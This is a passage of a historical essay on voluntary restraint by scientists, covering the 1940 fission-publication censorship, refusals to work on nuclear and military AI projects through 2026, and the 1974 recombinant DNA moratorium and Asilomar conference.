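Funding may also have helped. Joliot's team had needed publicity to raise money, whereas the Columbia group received a $40,000 government contract in November 1940. A physicist whose sponsor was preparing for war had less reason to want newspaper coverage. Because all these changes came within about a year, it is unclear from this episode which of them a voluntary agreement needs to succeed, though Lawrence's letter suggests that the war was essential.

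Smyth called the censorship "very successful in preventing publication" and congratulated American scientists on their complete cooperation. He was writing for the government, which had benefited from the censorship, but Weart, working from private letters thirty years later, also found that it was total within weeks. Physicists did not have to resist much temptation to publish for long, because most of those in America soon moved to war work and had little left to submit. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret.

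### Would the carbon figure have helped Germany?

The most serious claim for the censorship concerns graphite. Fission releases fast neutrons, but uranium-235 captures slow ones much more readily, and uranium-238 absorbs many neutrons of intermediate speed without splitting. Only about seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material such as graphite whose light nuclei slow the neutrons through repeated collisions.

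A good moderator must also absorb very few neutrons, because a chain reaction cannot lose many. Ordinary water slows neutrons quickly but absorbs too many. Heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs hardly any but is expensive to produce. Carbon, in the form of graphite, is cheap and plentiful, but a neutron loses only about 14 per cent of its energy in an average collision with a carbon nucleus. The neutron needs more than a hundred collisions to slow down, so even slight absorption could make graphite useless. A few parts per million of boron, a common impurity, can absorb enough neutrons to do this.

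Fermi and Anderson's measurement showed that graphite was suitable. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement and, in January 1941, reported a figure more than twice as high. Weart argues that German scientists then abandoned carbon and depended on heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. He wrote that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if Columbia had published its figure. The secrecy also kept the figure from British physicists, who followed the French exiles in treating carbon as an unlikely choice.

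The historian Mark Walker (2005), in *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, calls it a postwar myth that Bothe's mistake committed Germany to heavy water. The physicist Wilhelm Hanle showed in his own experiments that Bothe had not allowed enough for impurities in the graphite. Hanle sent his results to Army Ordnance, the weapons office that controlled the project. Officials there thought he was probably right and that very pure graphite would probably work, but that purifying it would be too expensive. Heavy water looked cheap by comparison, because Germany now controlled the Norwegian plant that had been the only producer before the war. Heisenberg had calculated that a reactor would need about five tonnes, which the plant seemed able to supply.

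If Walker is right, the officials who chose heavy water already knew what they would have learned about graphite from Columbia's figure. Publication could still have affected how they judged graphite's price. The American project had spent only about $3,200 on graphite and cadmium by November 1940, and its physicists expected to pay roughly $100,000 for the uranium and pure graphite in a large trial assembly. A published figure would have shown, months before Bothe's report reached Berlin, that somebody could already buy graphite pure enough for the purpose. The Germans might then have questioned their own estimate of the price. This is speculation, but it is the best case left for Weart's argument.

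A reactor would also have been only the first step toward a bomb. Walker points out that in 1940 and early 1941 most Germans believed the war was nearly won, so the army saw no need for a new super-weapon. In August 1945, British officers secretly recorded captured German physicists discussing the news of Hiroshima. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* recounts that Heisenberg told the others they would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to ask the government to employ 120,000 men. The physicists had reasons to explain their failure in a flattering way, but their project really was smaller than the American one. The Americans may have delayed a German reactor by withholding the carbon figure, but there is little sign that they prevented a German bomb.

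The other withheld papers probably mattered less, because German physicists reached the same conclusions on their own. Heisenberg worked out the theory of a reactor, largely from published research, in a secret survey he wrote for Army Ordnance in the winter of 1939–40. He named heavy water and very pure graphite as suitable moderators and noted that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an explosive of enormous power. He would have learned little that was new in principle from Szilard's February paper. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker arrived at Turner's idea about seven weeks after Turner, reporting on 17 July 1940 that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element that was easy to separate and would serve as an explosive. He too had built on published papers, though Walker does not say whether the Berkeley letter was one of them.

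Smyth later took a similar view of how much there was to hide. In about 1962, he wrote for the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, that scientists around the world had known the basic principles before the American project began in 1940.

German physicists read what the Americans still published. When Weizsäcker visited occupied Copenhagen in March 1941, he found the *Physical Review* there up to the issue of 15 January, photographed the most important papers, and arranged for the German legation to copy later issues as they arrived. So Breit's committee was withholding papers from people who were looking for them. By then the principles had been published, and the committee could still protect only the measurements and methods that came afterwards.

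### What a Soviet reader could infer from missing papers

Soviet physicists had also learned a good deal from the open literature. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged the military use of atomic energy that February. He cited numerous recent papers, most of them published abroad, as evidence that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. The Soviet Academy of Sciences had already set up a uranium commission in July 1940. The German invasion of June 1941 interrupted the work.

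Georgy Flerov wanted the Soviet Union to restart its uranium research. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium occasionally splits without being hit by a neutron, and no American had responded in print. He later served as a lieutenant in an air reconnaissance squadron and kept trying to follow uranium research in his spare time, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. He noticed that foreign journals, which had regularly published articles on the subject, no longer did, and concluded that other countries had classified the work because they were building a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to his former supervisor Igor Kurchatov, to the official in charge of wartime science and, in April 1942, to Stalin.

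Flerov was right, and he had worked it out from journals alone. Bostrom's warning that concealment can backfire fits this case, because Breit's committee had hidden the content of American research but not the fact that the Americans had stopped publishing it.

It is doubtful that Flerov's letter would have made a difference by itself, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. Soviet intelligence had begun to receive secret reports on foreign bomb research in the autumn of 1941 (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, 2025). On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy to resume uranium research and report on whether a bomb was possible.

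Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of the Soviet bomb project, credit both advice from scientists and intelligence reports. Flerov's inference probably strengthened the case for the project, but spies supplied the technical detail, which Kovalchuk's group estimates saved about a year.

German officials learned of the Allied effort from a Swedish newspaper report that Weizsäcker passed to them in September 1941.

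Secrecy also left the Americans unsure how far German uranium research had progressed. By April 1940 they had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium, but they could not read the results, which were modest. Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States paying for an atomic bomb without credible reports of a German project.

### From a committee to a law

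The voluntary system gradually turned into state secrecy, largely through the same people. In June 1940 Roosevelt placed the uranium committee under the new National Defense Research Committee. Five of the six members of Breit's subcommittee, including Breit himself, sat on the reorganised committee, which often consulted the sixth, Wigner. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects totalling about $300,000. Breit's arrangement still formally existed in June 1945, but Smyth found that almost no papers were reaching it by then.

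Newspapers and magazines remained under a voluntary system throughout the war. According to *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012), the Office of Censorship screened them for sensitive information, and from 1943 its list included atom smashing and atomic fission. The office could not punish editors, but a scientist or soldier who leaked defence secrets could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act of 1917.

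The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced voluntary secrecy with a legal requirement. All data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material for power became "restricted data", which was secret by default. The penalties for mishandling it included death. Congress left it unclear whether the law also applied to ideas that private citizens worked out for themselves.

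Nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, had already raised that problem. In the autumn of 1945 they held seminars on how the bomb worked, using prewar papers and Smyth's history, and wrote a book to show that any competent physicist could work this out. One chapter described implosion, in which a bomb compresses its core until a chain reaction can grow. This method, used in the Nagasaki bomb, was still secret.

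The authors agreed to let the War Department see the manuscript. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, warned that reviewers could not ask for specific deletions without revealing which guesses were correct. He recommended that the department say only that the book involved none of its work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted on removing the section. An official accused the physicists of having seen secret reports, and asked how else they could know the word "implosion". William Stephens, who led the group, answered that it was in Webster's dictionary.

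The authors agreed to cut the section if Groves would write that they were under no suspicion, but he declined. The government declassified implosion in 1951, after the Soviet Union had already mastered it.

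## Have scientists' refusals to build weapons stopped any weapon?

As far as anyone knows, no refusal by scientists has stopped a weapon that a government was determined to build. A few refusals changed public debate. One led Google to give up a military contract, but the Pentagon found other contractors.

Scientists who refuse to work on a weapon withhold their labour, whereas the physicists who kept their papers unpublished in 1940 continued their research. Critics of such refusals usually argue that somebody else will do the work. This replaceability argument is hard to rebut when the person refusing is one among thousands.

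### Rotblat and Wiener

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, worked on the bomb because he wanted a deterrent in case Hitler got one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled General Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. By the end of that year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home.

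When Joseph Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project, security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He easily refuted it, and the intelligence chief admitted it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944, and the first bomb test followed less than seven months later.

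Rotblat was not allowed to explain why he left, so his colleagues could hardly follow his example, though few of them seem to have been close to leaving anyway. He gathered from conversations before and after his departure that the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought that even these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, likewise found that few people at Los Alamos questioned continuing the work. In the obituary *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

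Rotblat had more influence after he left the Manhattan Project. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss how to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. That influence came from decades of campaigning, which he could probably have done even if he had stayed until the end of the war.

After the war, a scientist at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a paper on controlled missiles that Wiener had written for the government during the war. Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*, because he expected such missiles to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He admitted that the scientist could get the paper from the government with enough effort, so Wiener could "only protest *pro forma*".

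In *Pure Science*, even Fenwick (1947), a sympathetic socialist columnist, called Wiener's refusal to share an old paper an honourable act "of limited utility". Wiener also said he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". This could have hindered the military more, because a government can find another copy of an old paper but may not find another mathematician with the same ideas. However, nobody can measure the effect of papers that Wiener never published.

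### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 were much harder to ignore, because the government had asked for their opinion. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the "super", as the hydrogen bomb was then known.

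In a hydrogen bomb, a fission bomb heats deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse and release energy. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) expected that the designers would also need tritium, a still heavier form that ignites more easily. Once they had solved ignition, they could make the explosion larger just by adding deuterium, which is cheap. The committee estimated that the bomb would probably be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. It gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of success within five years.

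All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about how firmly the United States should bind itself:

- Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment. They wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced".
- Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop such weapons. They thought that existing instruments would very probably detect a test by any country that broke it.

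Both groups had to answer the objection that the Soviets would build the bomb anyway. The majority replied that an American programme would not deter the Soviets, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet super about as effectively as an American super could. The members still supported other nuclear weapons, and in the same report they urged the commission to consider producing more fissionable material and to step up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

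The eight were giving advice, and none of them promised in it to refuse to work on the bomb. In a report printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told President Truman that they could not finally settle the question themselves. On 31 January 1950 he announced that he had directed the commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union tested one in 1955 (Milestone Documents, *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*).

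Refusing to work on the hydrogen bomb might have had some effect in 1950. Los Alamos still did not know that August whether any such bomb was feasible, and the laboratory's *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) describes theoretical work proceeding "within the severe limits set by insufficient manpower". The laboratory did not blame the shortage on refusals, but skilled people were scarce, and losing a few more could have slowed the work.

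The hydrogen bomb project mainly lacked a workable design until 1951, when Edward Teller, who had wanted the bomb all along, did much to supply one. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably build the bomb too. Teller would have kept working even if everyone who disliked the bomb had refused to take part.

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. The Soviet government showed no inclination to negotiate, but the United States never offered the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, so nobody knows how the Soviets would have answered. The committee had also asked the commission to declassify enough information for a public statement, but the debate remained largely secret, and the advisers could not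 appeal to voters.

### Eighteen physicists in Göttingen

West German physicists appealed to voters after private approaches had failed. In 1956 their government was considering arming its new army, the Bundeswehr, with tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use. Members of the country's nuclear commission, including Otto Hahn and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, tried to talk ministers out of it, according to the University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"*. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then compared such weapons to advanced artillery. *Protest of the physicists* (Lorenz, 2011) treats this blunder as the trigger for the physicists' public appeal.

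On 12 April 1957 eighteen physicists and chemists, among them Heisenberg and Max Born, published the *Göttingen Declaration* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957, in translation). They wrote that each tactical nuclear weapon had an effect similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb, and that a small country like West Germany would be safest if it gave up nuclear weapons of every kind. None of them would help in any way with "the production, the tests, or the application" of atomic weapons, but they said they would go on working for the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

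These men had no German bomb project to veto, despite the title of the Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957). They would have been very hard to replace in such a project, since they included most of the country's best-known nuclear physicists. But West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil, and the Bundeswehr could get its weapons from the United States without German physicists' help. In the following years it did receive aircraft and missiles for nuclear warheads, though the warheads stayed in American custody.

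The declaration had more effect on politics. Lorenz found that it drew wide attention in an election year, forced the government to respond and gave later protest movements something to refer to. He also found that the signers were motivated by strategic considerations and the politics of science as well as moral responsibility, and that signing mostly did them good, with all eighteen becoming more prominent. Nobody was offering them the work they promised to refuse, so their promise is weak evidence that scientists will keep one that requires a sacrifice.

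### The boycott of "Star Wars" money

In the 1980s, American physicists refused grants from President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a partly space-based defence against nuclear missiles. Opponents called it "Star Wars". In the spring of 1985, SDI officials began recruiting university scientists and publicly described the response as overwhelming. In reply, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, started a petition. In July, Physics Today reported that the signers had pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". John Kogut and Michael Weissman ran a parallel campaign at the University of Illinois.

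By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Kogut told the press that the signers included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top twenty physics departments.

James Ionson, the SDI programme's chief scientist, said that the pledge would have no impact whatsoever, because most signers worked in fields the programme did not need. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986) reported that his office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research early in 1986 and could pay for only a tenth of them. On those figures, about 2,700 proposals would go unfunded, so if a physicist turned down a grant, the office could fund one of those instead.

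Ionson had an obvious interest in saying so, and the proposals were not necessarily good, but other evidence supports his claim. In autumn 1985, Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, while the director of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty had expressed interest in SDI contracts. Another SDI official said very little of the programme was basic research. Gronlund herself conceded many people were still willing to do the work.

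Scientists in industrial and government laboratories, whose skills may have been closer to what SDI needed, could not easily take the pledge. They had little control over where their funding came from, so taking it might in some cases have meant promising to resign. A group of them instead wrote to Congress, asking it to limit SDI to exploratory research.

The organisers also wanted to influence public opinion. In a longer text reproduced by the American Physical Society, the signers argued that their participation would "give legitimacy to this program" while its backers were seeking support in Congress. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, at Princeton, where 75 per cent of the physics faculty signed, they openly said they wanted to give the impression that scientists did not support SDI.

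That impression was largely accurate for physicists. An organisation opposed to SDI paid for a telephone poll of 549 members of the American Physical Society, whom the polling firm chose at random. In the poll, 54 per cent called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29 per cent disagreed. The same physicists favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77 to 21 per cent, which suggests that many who disliked the programme would not have boycotted all of its research.

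Some critics of SDI also disliked the boycott. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, had deep concerns about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution in restraining university research or pressuring colleagues. Signers also risked their other funding. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defence, had told senators that he was not keen to give department money, even for basic research, to people who openly rejected its aims.

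The United States never built the missile shield that Reagan described. Technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War explain this at least as well as the scientists' boycott does. Showing that the pledge changed votes would require evidence from inside Congress.

### The autonomous weapons pledge

In July 2018, AI researchers made a similar promise, to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without a human decision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, the signers held themselves to this standard because strong international laws did not yet exist. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals at the launch. The signers included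 Elon Musk and the founders of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

Some signers had rare skills, but arms makers could hire engineers who had not signed. Weapons with autonomous capabilities have since raised concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

The law that the signers wanted still does not exist. In October 2026, 163 states called in a UN committee for negotiations on an instrument. The following month, a conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years and left open whether it would be binding (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Any one country could block a decision there, and Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief called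 the result a "significant achievement" (Anews, 2026, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*), while Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pledge, called it an "empty agreement".

### Google's promise and its removal

The clearest success for refusers came at Google. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) recounts that Google abandoned the project and then adopted principles promising not to build weapons or certain surveillance technologies. The employees had influence because Google needed them, and probably also because it then had little military business to lose. The Pentagon needed Google less, and continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

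Google removed the promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and Hassabis co-wrote a blog post that cited global competition for leadership in AI. On 27 April 2026 more than 600 employees, including over twenty directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive to refuse all classified military work. Hours later Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on secret networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract bars the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, so Hassabis has not necessarily broken his own 2018 pledge.

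Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, had tried to stop the deal from inside, partly by making it cause more trouble for Google internally. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, and that the company then signed quietly. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director had also left over the military contracts. In October, the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind for similar reasons.

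*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori started at DeepMind working on AI for routing electricity more efficiently. Her case shows how general-purpose AI makes refusal harder. A physicist in 1950 could decline to work on the hydrogen bomb and study something else, but an engineer who improves a general model cannot keep her contribution out of its military uses. She may have to leave the company to refuse military work.

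### Does refusing only hand the work to someone else?

Teller made the replaceability argument to Fermi in October 1945. If a hydrogen bomb was possible, he wrote, they could not prevent it, only delay it by some years.

A company that refuses military work can be replaced, just as an individual scientist can. In February 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic from all Pentagon work after the company sought a contract clause against using its AI for mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed a deal for classified work the same month, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies covering AI on classified networks. Anthropic fought its exclusion in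 court.

One reply is that replacing scientists who refuse takes time and money. The next person may be less able or take longer to train, and even Teller granted that scientists could delay a weapon by years. This reply is strongest when few people have the necessary skill and most of them refuse together, as might have happened in a German bomb project, and it is weak when a programme turns away nine applicants in ten.

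Scientists who refuse to work on a weapon can also strengthen political opposition to it. Officials at the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) could easily find someone else to take a research contract, but not another Nobel laureate to vouch for the programme. When supporters of SDI formed their own scientific group in 1986, around 90 scientists joined, compared with the 6,500 who had signed the pledge to refuse SDI money. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, argued that every application for SDI money conveyed an "implicit scientific endorsement" to Congress. A scientist who refuses can withhold that endorsement even if a colleague takes the grant, but this only has an effect if the refusal is public and the government needs public support.

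Anthropic's refusal may have had a smaller effect of this kind by influencing the terms its rivals accept. Google included similar conditions in its proposed deal, according to Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive said he was confident that his company's contract ruled out the same uses. These conditions may be hard to enforce. Google's contract gives it no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and its employees had warned that on classified networks the company might never learn how the military used its models.

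## Why did the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA hold?

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of genetic experiment until an international meeting could assess the danger. The request had no legal force, but biologists seem to have followed it for seven months wherever their research could be observed.

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. They often join a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, so that the bacteria make many copies of the gene as they multiply.

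### From one cancelled experiment to a public letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the plan to Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some biologists feared that it might cause cancer in people. Bob Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called Berg to ask why he wanted to do the experiment. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that Berg dismissed the worry at first, then talked it over with colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later.

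Berg's decision bound nobody else, and the work soon became much easier. At a conference in 1973 Herbert Boyer described methods for combining DNA from any two organisms. The audience voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. Meanwhile other scientists were asking for plasmids, and some wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

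Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, explained the fear in a one-page letter to the journal *Science*. Laboratory workers were growing recombinant DNA in *E. coli*, which exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A new gene might therefore spread from a laboratory strain into bacteria that live in people, animals or plants. The committee asked scientists to defer:

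- **Type 1:** making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

For a third kind of work, putting animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only that researchers think carefully first. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that they had little experimental data.

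The signers were restricting their own field. They included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had recently published work on new plasmids carrying antibiotic resistance, which was close to the Type 1 experiments.

### What the Asilomar conference decided

The meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025) puts the attendance at about 150 people, mostly American scientists, along with 16 journalists and representatives of companies and government agencies. More than twenty members of the European Molecular Biology Organization and a Soviet delegation came. Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants.

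They agreed that most of the work should go ahead under precautions that matched the estimated risk. Some of these were physical, such as sealed cabinets and airlocks. As a biological precaution, researchers would put the new DNA into bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, using plasmids or viruses that could not move into other bacteria. If someone spilled a flask, the organism should die before its genes could spread.

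*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels. The "carrier" in the table is the plasmid or virus that takes the new DNA into the bacterium.

| Estimated risk | Example | Physical precautions | Bacteria and carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking | No special requirement |
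| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Staff-only access, no pipetting by mouth, cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones became available |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, low air pressure so that air flows inwards | Clearly less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
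| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful antibiotic | Airlocks, showers, treatment of outgoing air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

Three kinds of experiment remained off limits "at this time": cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

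So the conference lifted only part of the moratorium. Experiments with toxin genes remained deferred, as they had been since 1974. Tumour-virus experiments were allowed as moderate-risk work, but most of them required weakened bacteria that geneticists were still developing, so laboratories usually could not start right away.

James Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' document, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015). Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind, and he heckled the meeting, saying that nobody could even measure the risks.

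In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the conference statement, and any institution that took NIH funding had to follow them. Private companies complied voluntarily. Officials relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 2015 the rules placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

### How good is the evidence that everyone complied?

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Grace reached the same conclusion and noted that it had been unclear beforehand whether people would respect the moratorium.

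However, nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no violation has come to light. That is decent evidence about university biology, where people talk and a scientist who had done a deferred experiment would eventually have wanted to publish it, but very weak evidence about secret military laboratories. The Soviet Union had already begun a programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA, and it is unclear whether anyone in it did a deferred experiment during those seven months.

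### Why it held

Berg's committee asked for much less than Szilard had in 1939, when he wanted physicists to keep their fission results out of print indefinitely. The committee asked biologists to pause only two classes of experiment, and it called for a meeting where scientists would reconsider the pause. The main reason sceptics complied was probably that they had only a few months to wait and could then argue their case at the meeting.

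The field was also small. The methods were new, and several of their developers signed the letter. Other laboratories were still asking for plasmids, so the signers could probably have slowed a determined violator by declining to send any. This advantage would not have lasted, because the methods were easy to use and more groups were planning to adopt them.

Grace lists the cooperation of funding bodies among the factors that seemed to matter. Funding explains obedience to the guidelines better than it explains the moratorium, because the NIH did not formally make its money conditional on following them until 1976. But American biologists could see in 1974 that the committee had addressed part of its letter to the head of their main funder, and few would have wanted to explain a breach when they next applied for a grant.

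Scientists also cooperated because they feared legislation. Berg later wrote that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). Cobb's *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) likewise attributes the Asilomar vote to fear that federal rules would be harsher. Congress never passed a law on the subject, and the guidelines were far easier to loosen than a law would have been to repeal.

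Commercial rivalry had hardly begun, though it was closer than most participants knew. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the whole effort would have looked like a get-rich-quick scheme. In 1980 the Bayh-Dole Act let American universities own inventions they had made with federal money, and venture capital poured in. Researchers then stopped discussing their work openly for fear that a competitor would beat them to it, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which says the meeting probably could not be repeated now.

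### Were the fears worth acting on?

The danger of accidents turned out to be close to non-existent. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) call Asilomar a "remarkable success story" in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, but even they think the participants greatly overstated the danger. Biologists later found, for example, that DNA often moves between species in nature, which makes laboratory combinations less strange than they seemed in 1975.

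The pause may have been sensible even if the disaster it guarded against was unlikely. The participants wrote at the time that many of the hazards might prove less serious than they suspected. They expected to revise the rules, and the NIH did. The episode also improved laboratory safety generally, because newcomers from other fields had been handling microbes in ways that shocked trained microbiologists.

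It is harder to say whether the precautions would have worked against a real threat. The weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its developers believed. Grace gives an example in which organisms escape about once a month and safety procedures halve the rate. The procedures would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if the organism could destroy civilisation.

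Grace also doubts that the same group would have shut down a large area of research if the experiments had looked dangerous but nobody could prove they were. Many of them wanted to get back to work, and many believed on principle that nobody should constrain science. The moratorium is good evidence that scientists will give up a few experiments for a few months, but weak evidence about whether they would accept an indefinite halt.

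### What the organisers kept off the agenda

Berg and his fellow organisers confined the meeting to laboratory safety. The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained that same year that it had given "no explicit consideration" to broader social or ethical implications, including the eventual genetic engineering of humans (quoted by the campaign site Inf'OGM, 2025). The historian Charles Weiner later wrote that the focus was "on the means, not the ends" (quoted by GMWatch, 2025, another campaign site). Science for the People, a group of left-wing critics, sent a document, which the organiser Sydney Brenner said most people "just read and threw away". None of the group's members attended, and one said that a single left-winger among 150 people would have been a set-up.

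Defenders of the meeting usually argue that it could only have settled a narrow question. After four days, participants could vote on containment levels but not on whether humans should redesign life. Berg also thought that scientists earned much public trust by raising the alarm about their own work.

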